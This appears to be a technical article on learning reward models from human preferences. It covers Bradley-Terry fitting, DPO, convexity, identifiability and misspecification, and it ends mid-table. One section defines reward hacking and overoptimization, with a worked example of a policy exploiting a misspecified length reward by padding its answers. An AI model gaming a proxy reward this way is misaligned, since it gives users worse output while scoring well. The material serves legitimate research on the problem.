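# Simple or Expressive Reward Models: Convexity, Unique Optima and Misspecification in Learning from Preferences

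## How a reward is learned from preferences, and what convexity guarantees

A reward model is a function that assigns a number to each response to a prompt. Developers fit it to people's choices between pairs of responses, so that the responses people tend to choose get higher numbers. They then train an AI system to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and it remains a common way to train for qualities such as helpfulness or tone, which no program can check.

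Reward models differ in expressivity, the range of scoring functions they can represent. A linear reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and response, and fitting changes only the weights. This restriction makes the fit a convex problem, in which every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum, so ordinary solvers can approach the best possible fit. A reward model built from a large neural network can represent far more functions but lacks that guarantee. However, a linear reward may be misspecified, meaning that no setting of its weights matches what people want, and more data does not fix this.

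### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual pipeline in three phases. First, developers train a pretrained language model on examples of good answers. The resulting model serves as the reference policy, and a policy is a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Second, this model produces two responses to each of many prompts, annotators choose between them, and developers fit a reward model to the choices. Third, developers train the policy to earn a high reward without moving too far from the reference.

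In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert explains that choices are collected because people can reliably tell which of two answers is better even when they can't yet write the better one themselves. Some interfaces let annotators grade how much better one answer is, on scales of up to eight points, but almost every developer reduces the grades to a chosen and a rejected response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from the PRISM dataset in which two models were asked who the president of South Africa was. One answered Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that answer.

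To turn such choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. A textbook with the same title as the survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), starts from the idea that each item has a hidden positive strength p, and that item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward, p = eʳ, gives the form that reward models use:

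P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give even odds, a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change it.

Fitting means choosing the reward function under which the recorded choices are most probable. Write y_w for the response that won a comparison on prompt x and y_l for the one that lost. Maximizing the probability of the data is the same as minimizing the average, over all comparisons, of the log loss:

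−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss on that comparison is 0.13 if the reward function scores the winner 2 higher than the loser, and 2.13 if it scores the winner 2 lower.

For the last phase, let π be the policy in training and π_ref the reference policy. Training maximizes

average reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π / π_ref). It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π shifts probability towards responses that the reference policy rarely produces. The coefficient β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps π close to the reference policy because the annotators judged responses from that policy, and the fitted reward is most trustworthy for similar responses. Developers usually run this phase with a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization in the early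 large systems.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, merges the last two phases. The derivation begins with the best policy for a given reward r. Define

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r and putting the result into the training objective turns the objective, for each prompt, into β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its best, zero, only when π equals π_r. So π_r is the optimal policy. Read in the other direction, the same equation expresses the reward through the policy:

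r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over all possible responses. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two responses to one prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, averaged over comparisons:

−log σ( β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) )

Training on this loss is ordinary classification and requires no separate reward model or sampling from the policy. The quantity β log(π / π_ref) serves as the reward, so Rafailov and colleagues call it an implicit reward. They prove that it can represent any reward function, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, provided that π_ref gives every response positive probability and π can be any distribution.

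### Where the loss is convex

A function is convex when the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. For a reward gap t, the log loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Its second derivative, σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), is positive for every t, so the curve bends upwards everywhere and the loss is convex in t.

Suppose first that the reward of each response in the dataset is a free parameter. Each gap is then the difference of two parameters, which is linear in the rewards. A convex function of a linear expression is convex, and an average of convex functions is convex, so the log loss is convex in the rewards.

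The loss stays convex if the rewards are linear in the parameters, meaning r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a fixed list of features and w is a list of weights. In language models the features usually come from the last hidden layer of a pretrained network, which has 4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3. If developers freeze the network and fit only w, the task becomes logistic regression on differences between feature lists, as Liu and colleagues point out. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) use this setting for their theory in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, but note that OpenAI also trained the features of InstructGPT's reward model.

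When the features are also trainable, the loss is generally not convex, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose the reward gap on some comparison is u · v, the product of a weight in one layer and a weight in the next. At both u = v = 1 and u = v = −1, the gap is 1 and the loss is 0.31. Halfway between these points, at u = v = 0, the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The loss therefore rises above the line between the two points, which a convex function cannot do.

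The general reason lies in the chain rule. If the gap is a function g of the parameters and ℓ is the log loss, the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ(g) is

ℓ″(g) ∇g ∇gᵀ + ℓ′(g) ∇²g

The first term never curves the loss downwards. The second is zero for a linear reward, because ∇²g is zero, but for a neural network it can curve the loss either way. Zhu and colleagues also proved a bound for nonlinear rewards, but the curvature of the reward function adds a term that does not shrink as comparisons accumulate. They left open how to remove it. They also proved that the true parameters still attain the global minimum of the loss when data is unlimited and the true reward belongs to the class. With a neural network, however, a solver is not guaranteed to find that minimum.

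The DPO loss is likewise convex in the log-ratios, but not in the weights of an actual language model. It is convex in w if the policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(w · φ), because the normalizing sum cancels between the two responses.

### The Hessian of the linear fit and four properties

For a linear reward, let z_i = φ(x_i, y_w) − φ(x_i, y_l) be the feature difference, winner minus loser, in comparison i. With n comparisons the loss is

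L(w) = (1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−w · z_i))

Differentiating once gives the gradient, −(1/n) Σ σ(−w · z_i) z_i. Each comparison pulls the weights towards the winner's features, and it pulls harder the more wrongly the current weights rank the pair. Differentiating again gives the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

H(w) = (1/n) Σ s_i z_i z_iᵀ, with s_i = σ(w · z_i)(1 − σ(w · z_i))

The curvature of the loss in a direction v is therefore

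vᵀHv = (1/n) Σ s_i (v · z_i)²

Each s_i lies between 0 and 1/4. It is largest when the two rewards are equal and close to zero when the outcome is nearly certain. Statisticians call the same matrix the Fisher information, which measures how much information the comparisons give about w.

Four properties that discussions of "convex" reward fitting often run together can be read off this formula.

Convexity requires only that vᵀHv is never negative. A sum of squares with positive coefficients satisfies this for any data whatever.

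A function is strictly convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph lies strictly above the graph, except at the endpoints. Such a function has at most one minimizer. The loss here is strictly convex exactly when no nonzero vector v satisfies v · z_i = 0 for every comparison i. Including prompt length as a feature, for example, violates this condition. Both responses in a comparison have the same prompt, so the difference in this feature is always zero and its weight can take any value without changing the loss. The loss then has either infinitely many minimizers or none.

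Strong convexity requires the curvature to stay above some fixed positive number in every direction and at every point. It matters because it ties the loss to the weights: weights whose loss is close to the minimum must themselves be close to the minimizer. The log loss never has this property over all possible weights, since s_i shrinks towards zero as the gap grows. At a gap of 10 it is about 0.00005. *Perfect Sampling from Pairwise Comparisons* (2022) contains the remedy, which is to confine the gaps to a bounded interval. Zhu and colleagues do so by assuming that the weight vector has length at most B and every feature vector length at most L. No gap can then exceed 2LB in size, and each s_i is at least

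γ = 1 / (2 + e^(−2LB) + e^(2LB))

Even this gives strong convexity only in directions that the comparisons cover. The guarantee also weakens quickly as LB grows, with γ falling from about 0.1 at LB = 1 to about 0.00005 at LB = 5.

*Condition Number Analysis of Logistic Regression* (Freund, Grigas and Mazumder, 2018) shows that whether the loss has a finite minimizer depends on whether the data contains conflicts. If every nonzero weight vector ranks at least one comparison incorrectly, the loss has a unique finite minimizer, with positive curvature there in every direction. If some weight vector ranks every comparison correctly, the data is separable. Each doubling of those weights then widens every gap and lowers the loss, which approaches zero but never reaches it.

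### One pair in which the same side always wins

The simplest case has two responses, A and B, and one unknown, the gap d = r(A) − r(B). If annotators chose A every time, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which is 0.69 at d = 0, 0.31 at d = 1 and 0.007 at d = 5. Its second derivative is positive everywhere, so the loss is strictly convex and has at most one minimizer. In this case it has none, because the slope is negative everywhere and increasing d always lowers the loss.

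This changes if B wins even one comparison. If B wins one in ten, the loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.9, which gives d = log 9, or about 2.2.

When annotators all agree, practitioners have two standard remedies. A norm bound keeps |d| from exceeding some B. The minimum is then finite, at d = B, but the data determines only its sign, and the practitioner's choice of B determines its size. A ridge penalty instead adds (λ/2)d² to the loss for some λ > 0. The minimum is at d ≈ 1.6 when λ = 0.1 and at d ≈ 3.4 when λ = 0.01, so the same unanimous votes yield a predicted win rate for A of 84% or 97%, depending on λ.

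With many weights, the penalty adds λ to the curvature in every direction, so the loss is strongly convex and has a unique finite minimizer for any data. *Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation* (2020) confirms that any positive λ gives finite estimates, even when only part of the data is separable. A norm bound also guarantees a minimizer, but there may be several if the loss has a flat direction. *Finite sample rates for logistic regression with small noise or few samples* (2023) notes that for each norm bound, some penalty λ ≥ 0 gives the same solution.

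Separable data is common when the features come from a language model. If the difference vectors are linearly independent, as they normally are with 4,096 features and 4,000 comparisons, some w gives every comparison a gap of exactly 1 in the right direction. A solver without a bound or penalty on the weights will still return finite weights, but their size depends on when it stopped. In DPO, where the growing gap is a difference of log-ratios, the policy's probability for the losing response approaches zero.

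### Four sources of error

A developer can end up with a bad system even with a perfect solver, because the total error has other sources. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, review the standard way to divide a trained model's excess risk into three parts. For preferences, the excess risk is the model's expected loss on new comparisons minus the lowest expected loss that any predictor of the choices could achieve.

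- Optimization error arises when the solver stops short. It is the gap between the training loss that the solver reached and the lowest training loss available in the class.
- Estimation error arises from having too little data. The training loss on a finite sample differs from the expected loss, so the weights that suit the sample are not quite the weights that suit the population.
- Misspecification arises when the class is wrong. It is the gap between the best expected loss within the class and the best that any predictor could reach. A reward function that is too simple causes it, and so do people whose choices do not follow the Bradley-Terry model.

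Jiao and colleagues show that the excess risk is at most the sum of these terms, with the estimation error counted twice. Convexity removes only the optimization error. For the linear fit, Zhu and colleagues observe that stopping the solver ε above the minimum adds only ε to their bound. Because the loss is convex, more computation can make ε arbitrarily small, even for separable data, where the loss approaches its lower limit while the weights grow indefinitely.

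Convexity does not remove estimation error. In their analysis, the error in the weights, measured in the directions that the comparisons cover, shrinks in proportion to √(d/n) for d features and n comparisons, so halving it takes four times the data. A linear reward often has less estimation error than a large network because it has fewer weights, not because of convexity. Restricting the model to fewer weights also tends to increase misspecification.

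The excess risk concerns how well the reward model predicts choices, but developers use the model to optimize a policy, which introduces a fourth error. According to Liu and colleagues, this error depends on how wrong the fitted reward is at the responses that optimization selects, rather than on its average error over the comparisons, and optimization favours responses whose fitted reward is too high. A convex reward fit also does not make policy training convex. Lambert remarks that RLHF adopted the optimizers of reinforcement learning without their convergence guarantees, which assume a fixed and known reward.

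Researchers call this fourth error reward hacking when it is severe. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which gave the term its first formal definition, uses it for cases in which optimizing an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. The usual sign is that the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. Overoptimization is the measured pattern in which the true reward rises and then falls. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) is stricter and counts a policy as reward hacking only when its true reward drops below that of the policy it started from.

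A linear reward can fit its training comparisons perfectly and still be wrong about other answers. Suppose that the true reward of an answer is 0 at 50 words, 2 at 200 words and −1 at 800 words. Annotators compare only 50-word answers with 200-word answers, and they choose the longer one 88% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for a gap of 2. The reward model has one feature, the number of words. With unlimited comparisons, the convex fit reproduces the annotators' choice rates exactly. Optimization error and estimation error are zero, and so is misspecification as measured on these comparisons. But the fitted line gives an 800-word answer a reward of 10, when its true reward is −1.

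Now let the reference policy write 50-word and 200-word answers 49.5% of the time each, and 800-word answers 1% of the time. The formula for π_r gives the optimal policy at each strength of the KL penalty:

| Penalty β | Share of 800-word answers | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 2% | 1.31 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 6% | 1.69 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 9% | 1.99 | 1.05 |
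| 2 | 45% | 5.27 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 98% | 9.85 | −0.95 |

At β = 4 the true reward has begun to fall, though the policy still beats the reference. At β = 2 the true reward is below the reference's, which also meets the stricter definition. The cause is poor coverage, because the annotators' comparisons did not represent the responses that the trained policy produced. Neither a better solver nor more comparisons between the same two lengths would change the results in the table.

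How much a policy can gain from a given amount of data is the question of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (here a spread, not the logistic function). A developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the furthest that the policy may move from the reference. A prompt makes each possible response relevant with probability p. The average gain in true reward is then at most

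σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget cannot raise this ceiling and exposes the policy to errors in the learned reward. The paper concludes that the budget should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. It tests the law by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the annotators and fitting proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to up to 300,000 of its choices. The predicted curve accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. By that law, when data is the limiting factor, increasing the comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about a tenth.

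The proof of the ceiling holds however the policy uses the comparisons, so within this model the same ceiling applies to a linear reward fitted to its exact optimum and to a neural network.

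## When comparisons determine a single reward function

Even unlimited data and a perfect solver may not determine the reward function, because different reward functions can predict exactly the same choices. Identifiability concerns which changes to the reward function could not be detected with any amount of a given kind of data. The simplest setting has no features. Each response has its own free reward value, which the developer fits to the votes.

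### A constant that no vote can detect

Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves the loss unchanged. The loss is therefore never strictly convex when each reward is a free parameter, whatever the dataset.

Statisticians remove this freedom by convention, usually by setting one item's reward to zero or making all the rewards sum to zero. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) compare these two constraints in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*. Both give the same predictions, but the sum constraint gives the smallest total variance of the estimates, while a badly chosen reference item can make the estimates for all the other items look more uncertain. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about reward models. In general, the reward function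 that maximizes the likelihood of the preferences is not unique, but it is if the reward of a reference action is known.

In language-model data, annotators usually compare two responses to the same prompt, so the comparisons leave a separate additive constant undetermined for each prompt. If one response has a reward of 5 and a response to another prompt has a reward of 3, we therefore cannot tell which is better. This is harmless in policy training because adding c(x) to every reward on prompt x multiplies both exp(r/β) and the normalizing sum Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), and the factor cancels in the formula for the optimal policy π_r.

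### Connected comparisons and wins in both directions

The comparisons form a graph in which each response is a point and a line joins any two responses that annotators compared. If the graph splits into separate pieces, a different constant can be added to the rewards in each piece without changing the predicted preferences for any compared pair. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, note that no amount of data can then rank two items from different pieces. If the graph is connected, unlimited votes on each compared pair determine the difference between their rewards, and adding these differences along a path gives the difference between any two responses.

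With finitely many votes, the estimate is finite and unique up to an additive constant exactly when, for every division of the items into two nonempty groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other (Zermelo, 1929; Ford, 1957). Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each vote, we can follow arrows from any item to any other. Connection alone is not enough, because the pair in which A always wins is connected but has no finite estimate.

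The condition is necessary. Suppose group G never lost a vote to the rest. Raising every reward in G by the same amount doesn't change the gaps within either group, and it never makes a vote between the groups less probable. If G won any of those votes, the loss keeps falling as the rewards in G rise, so it has no minimum. If there were no votes between the groups, the loss stays the same, so the votes can't determine the gap between the groups.

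The condition is also sufficient. If the rewards move steadily in any direction other than a pure shift, some items rise less than others. By the condition, at least one of the slowest-rising items has beaten an item that rises faster, so the reward gap for that vote goes to minus infinity and its loss goes to infinity. The total loss therefore grows without limit in every direction except a pure shift, which leaves it unchanged. A convex function with this property has a minimum, and the minimum is unique once the constant is fixed because the loss is then strictly convex.

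Three responses to one prompt show the possible outcomes:

| Votes | r(A) − r(B) | r(B) − r(C) | Fitted chance that A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B 3–1, B beats C 3–1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 90% |
| A beats B 3–1, nobody compares C | 1.10 | undetermined | undetermined |
| A beats B 3–1, B beats C 4–0 | 1.10 | grows without limit | approaches 100% |
| A beats B 4–0, A beats C 4–0 | grows without limit | undetermined | approaches 100% |
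| A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, once each | 0 | 0 | 50% |

In the first row, nobody compared A with C, so the 90% comes entirely from the Bradley-Terry model, which multiplies the two odds of 3 to 1 to get 9 to 1. In the fourth row, the comparisons are connected, but B and C both lost every vote to A, so the votes give no basis for ranking them. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give a procedure that follows the arrows and classifies each pair's fitted probability as strictly between 0 and 1, exactly 0 or 1, or arbitrary. They recommend running it before any solver, because when a solver hits its iteration limit, the usual reason is that the estimates don't exist.

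The last row satisfies the condition, so the optimum is finite and unique, but its predictions can be badly wrong. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 90% of the time. Even with unlimited votes, the fit gives three equal rewards and predicts 50% for every pair. No three rewards can represent a cycle, so a unique optimum doesn't show that the model can represent people's preferences.

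When the condition holds, computation is easy. Zermelo's own algorithm works with the strengths p = eʳ and repeatedly replaces each p_i by

(number of wins of i) / Σ_j n_ij / (p_i + p_j)

where n_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) confirms that this converges from any positive starting point.

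How accurate the estimate is depends on the pattern of comparisons. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, bound the error in the gap between items i and j, among n items whose true rewards lie in a bounded range, by a constant times

√(R_ij log n) + (log n)² / λ₂

Here R_ij is the electrical resistance between i and j if every comparison were a one-ohm resistor, and λ₂ measures how well connected the whole network is. Resistance adds up along a chain, and parallel routes reduce it. If A and C are linked only through B, with equal numbers of votes on both lines, adding as many direct votes between A and C as there are on each line cuts the resistance between them to a third, and the first term by a factor of about 1.7.

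Reward-model data fails these conditions almost completely. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts it with a public chatbot arena, where 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times. In a typical alignment dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses have N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate rewards from random pairs takes at least on the order of N log N. The comparison graph consists of isolated pairs, and with one vote per pair, every estimated reward gap is infinite. Developers avoid this by computing rewards from features that responses share, so a vote on one pair also affects the estimates for others. The covariance of the feature differences then determines what can be learned from the votes.

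### What trajectories and demonstrations leave open

At each step of a multi-step task, an agent in state s takes action a, arrives in state s′ and earns a reward R(s, a, s′). The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, discounted by a further factor of γ < 1 at each step. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) shows what several kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, would leave undetermined about the reward function in finite environments like this.

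Suppose that annotators compare whole trajectories and follow the Bradley-Terry model, with returns in place of rewards. Their choices say nothing about transitions that the agent can never reach. They also cannot detect some cases of potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and replaces R(s, a, s′) by

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a trajectory, each later state's Φ is added at one step and subtracted at the next, so only −Φ at the starting state remains. If Φ has the same value at all starting states, every return shifts by the same constant and no choice probability changes, although the rewards of single steps may change a lot. Skalse and colleagues prove that there is no further ambiguity.

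Comparing fragments of trajectories removes the remaining ambiguity. An empty fragment has a return of zero, so if annotators prefer a one-step fragment to the empty one with probability P, the reward of that step is log(P / (1 − P)). The size of the difference in return can be recovered from how often annotators make mistakes. If they never made mistakes, their choices would give only an ordering of the fragments, which never determines the scale of the reward and in some environments leaves much more undetermined. But this advantage of noisy choices depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form, and the paper warns that real annotators are unlikely to satisfy such assumptions perfectly.

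Demonstrations generally contain less information than comparisons. If a demonstrator takes only optimal actions, and sometimes takes each of them, the demonstrations show only which actions are best in each state. Any reward function with the same best actions fits them. If the demonstrator takes better actions more often, with probabilities given by an exponential formula like Bradley-Terry's, the reward functions that fit can differ only by potential shaping and redistribution. Redistribution moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same.

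### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. Potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number do not change the optimal policies in a fixed environment. Bradley-Terry comparisons of trajectories and the demonstrations just described are therefore each sufficient for finding an optimal policy in that environment.

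Error-free comparisons may not determine a single reward function. Suppose that an agent can take a sure return of 1 or toss a coin for 0 or x. Comparing the three returns gives the same ordering for x = 1.5 and x = 3, but the sure return has the higher expected return when x = 1.5, and the coin toss does when x = 3.

The scale of the rewards also matters when training includes a KL penalty, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. In the word-count example, halving β from 4 to 2 turned a policy that beat the reference policy into one that did worse than it. When annotators are unanimous, the norm bound or ridge penalty sets the size of the rewards, so a developer who chooses the bound or ridge penalty is in effect also choosing the strength of the KL penalty.

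Ambiguity about the reward that is harmless in one environment can cause serious errors in another. Suppose that a delivery robot's action leads to a dry path or a wet path equally often, and that the true reward is 1 either way. A reward of 11 for dry and −9 for wet has the same expected value, so demonstrations cannot rule it out. But if the robot moves to a new environment, the action's expected value under this second reward is 9 where the path is dry 90% of the time and −7 where it is dry 10% of the time, while its true value is still 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, wherever the transition probabilities differ, any expected rewards for the actions can be produced by some reward function that fits the demonstrations.

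Bradley-Terry comparisons of trajectories avoid this failure, since annotators see which path the robot took. But they don't determine the rewards of unreachable transitions, and a new environment may make some of those transitions reachable.

These theorems assume that annotators compare every possible trajectory many times. In practice, they compare only a sample, and if each response's reward is a free parameter, a response that nobody compared can have any reward. This matters once optimization moves the policy towards such responses. Similarly, policies that differ on responses absent from the data can have the same DPO loss.

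### Learning how much people disagree

A more detailed model of people's answers can cost a guarantee. The Bradley-Terry model has one number per response, so it treats a pair that splits annotators evenly as a pair of equal quality, even if half of them love one response and half hate it. A Gaussian reward model also learns a spread. It assumes that the value people place on a response varies normally around a mean r with standard deviation s, which gives

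P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is now the cumulative normal distribution. With means 1 apart and both standard deviations equal to 1, A wins 76% of the time.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that pairwise comparisons alone do not identify this model. As before, adding a constant to every mean leaves the predicted preference probabilities unchanged. So does multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number, because that number cancels in the fraction. The Bradley-Terry model avoids this second ambiguity only by fixing the size of the noise in advance.

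Their repair adds labels for single responses. Choose two thresholds, τ₁ < τ₂, and record whether the value of a response exceeds each one. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that it does, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which the cumulative normal distribution equals q₁ and q₂. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁

If the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response exceeds them with probabilities 84% and 50% respectively, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 2 and r = 1. Two thresholds are enough because each gives one equation for the two unknowns, r and s.

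The method predicted preferences and trained policies better than the alternatives it was tested against on four datasets whose annotators disagreed. Existing datasets rarely contain such threshold labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them with other reward models or with language models acting as judges, and set the thresholds at quantiles of those scores. The anchors make the answer unique, but its accuracy depends on the models that produced the scores.

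### An expert who may answer "incomparable"

Convexity itself is the casualty in a master's thesis from the Politecnico di Milano, Bianconi (2025), *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*. Here an expert compares two trajectories on several objectives, such as speed and safety, and may answer that the first is better, that the second is better, that they are equally good, or that they are incomparable. Write Δ for the list of differences between the two trajectories, one for each objective. The thesis requires six properties of any model of the expert:

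1. If every difference goes to plus infinity, the probability of "first is better" goes to 1.
2. If every difference goes to minus infinity, the probability of "second is better" goes to 1.
3. If every difference goes to zero, the probability of "equally good" goes to 1.
4. If the differences grow without limit but with conflicting signs, the probability of "incomparable" goes to 1.
5. If all the differences are equal, the probability of "incomparable" is 0.
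6. On a straight line between any two of the situations in 1 to 4 that call for different answers, the probabilities of those answers only rise or only fall.

No model with properties 4 and 5 has a convex log loss. With two objectives and Δ = (t, −t), the expert almost certainly answers "incomparable" when t is far from 0 in either direction, so the loss on that answer is near zero. At t = 0, the answer has probability 0 and its loss is infinite. A convex function cannot be low at both ends of a line and high between them. The loss is still not convex if the probabilities are slightly less extreme. For example, if the probability of "incomparable" is 90% at (5, −5) and (−5, 5) but 10% at (0, 0), the loss is 0.11 at the ends and 2.30 in the middle.

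*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) proves the result for two or more objectives under weaker assumptions. These require only that the appropriate answer be the most probable one in each limiting situation.

Bianconi also built a convex model by dropping "equally good" and giving "incomparable" a constant score. This model assigns the same probabilities at (5, −5) as at (0, 0), so it does not distinguish a sharp conflict from a tie. Bianconi fitted it and two non-convex models to 5,000 simulated answers, then measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between predicted and true probabilities, which is zero when they agree. When the simulated expert followed one of the non-convex models, the convex model's divergence was 0.079 or 0.135, depending on which one, while a non-convex model of the same kind as the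 expert had a divergence of at most 0.005.

Losing convexity did little visible harm to the optimization in a small grid world with 44,850 labelled pairs. Ten runs of each non-convex fit ended with losses within 0.1% of one another for one model and 0.7% for the other. This agreement is encouraging, though all ten runs could have missed the global minimum. For two objectives, Drago and colleagues show how to find the global minimum by solving a finite number of convex problems and keeping the best answer.

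In the model that Drago and colleagues propose, even the global minimum does not identify the separate objectives. Suitably varied comparisons determine their sum, but they determine the size of the conflict between the objectives only up to scale. With two objectives, the comparisons also do not determine which is which. With three or more, infinitely many rotations of the objectives fit the data equally well.

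### How a restriction picks one reward

Restricting the class of rewards can remove ambiguity, but only by assuming something about the true reward. In the robot example, a developer could require the reward to depend only on the state and the action, not on which path the robot ends up on. Reward can then no longer be redistributed between the paths, so the action's reward must be 1. That is correct if the true reward is 1 on both paths. If the true reward is 2 on a dry path and 0 on a wet one, the demonstrations look the same and the restricted fit still gives 1, but in a setting where the path is dry 90% of the time, the true expected reward is 1.8. Skalse and colleagues observe that such a restriction can only reduce ambiguity, and that the assumption behind it "may or may not be warranted".

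The same thing happens with linear rewards. Suppose that in every comparison one answer is 100 words longer than the other and cites one more source, and that people choose the longer answer 73% of the time. If the reward has one weight per 100 words and another per source, any two weights that add up to 1 fit the votes perfectly. Dropping sources gives a unique optimum with a weight of 1 on length, while dropping length gives one with a weight of 1 on sources. Keeping both and adding a very small ridge penalty gives a third unique optimum, with weights of about a half each.

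All three fits are convex and predict the votes equally or almost equally well, but they score a 500-word answer that cites nothing and a 100-word answer that cites two sources differently. The scores are 5 and 1 under the length model, about 2.5 and 1.5 under the ridge model, and 0 and 2 under the source model. If people care only about sources, a policy trained on either of the first two models would learn to pad its answers. More votes of the same kind would make the estimate of the sum of the two weights more precise, but would not determine how to divide it between them.

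## A linear reward on fixed features: what is proved and what fails

If some weighted sum of the features equals the true reward, the convex fit approaches the true weights in the directions that the comparisons cover, but Zhu and colleagues prove that a policy trained on the fitted reward can still be bad at every sample size. If no weighted sum equals the true reward, the fit still has a unique optimum, but its weights depend on which pairs the annotators compared.

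### The estimation bound

The analysis keeps the fixed features, the Bradley-Terry model and the bounds L and B on the lengths of the feature and weight vectors. It also assumes that the true reward is w* · φ(x, y), where the weight vector w* has length at most B and entries that sum to zero. The estimate ŵ minimizes the log loss over all weight vectors that meet these two conditions.

Let z_i again be the feature difference in comparison i, and let S = (1/n) Σ z_i z_iᵀ. For a vector v, define ‖v‖_S = √(vᵀSv). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

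‖ŵ − w*‖_S ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n) )

where d is the number of features, C is a universal constant and γ is the lower bound on curvature that follows from L and B.

The proof starts from the fact that the fitted weights ŵ minimise the loss, so the loss at ŵ is no higher than at the true weights w*. But the loss curves upwards by at least γ in covered directions, so ŵ can be far from w* only if the loss slopes down steeply from w*. The slope at w* is an average of n independent errors, one per vote. Each error has mean zero because the true weights give the correct probability for each vote. The average is therefore of order √(d/n), and dividing by γ gives the bound.

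The quantity on the left is the typical error in the predicted reward gap over the pairs that annotators compared, because ‖v‖_S² is the average of (v · z_i)². It is not the distance between the two weight vectors. If no comparison varies the features in some direction, an error in that direction adds nothing to it, however large the error is. Suppose that only k of the n comparisons vary a certain feature, by one unit each, and that nothing else varies in those k. The bound on the error in that feature's weight is then of order √(d/k), so the other n − k comparisons don't tighten it.

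### Four responses and one unlucky vote

Zhu and colleagues' counterexample uses a feature that differs between the two responses in only one comparison. There is one prompt with four responses, and the true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9). Annotators compare A with B in n − 1 comparisons and B with C in the remaining one. The last two columns give the fitted rewards for large n and B = 2.

| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward if C beats B | Fitted reward if B beats C |
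|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | −1.36 | 1.46 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | −1.46 | 1.36 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

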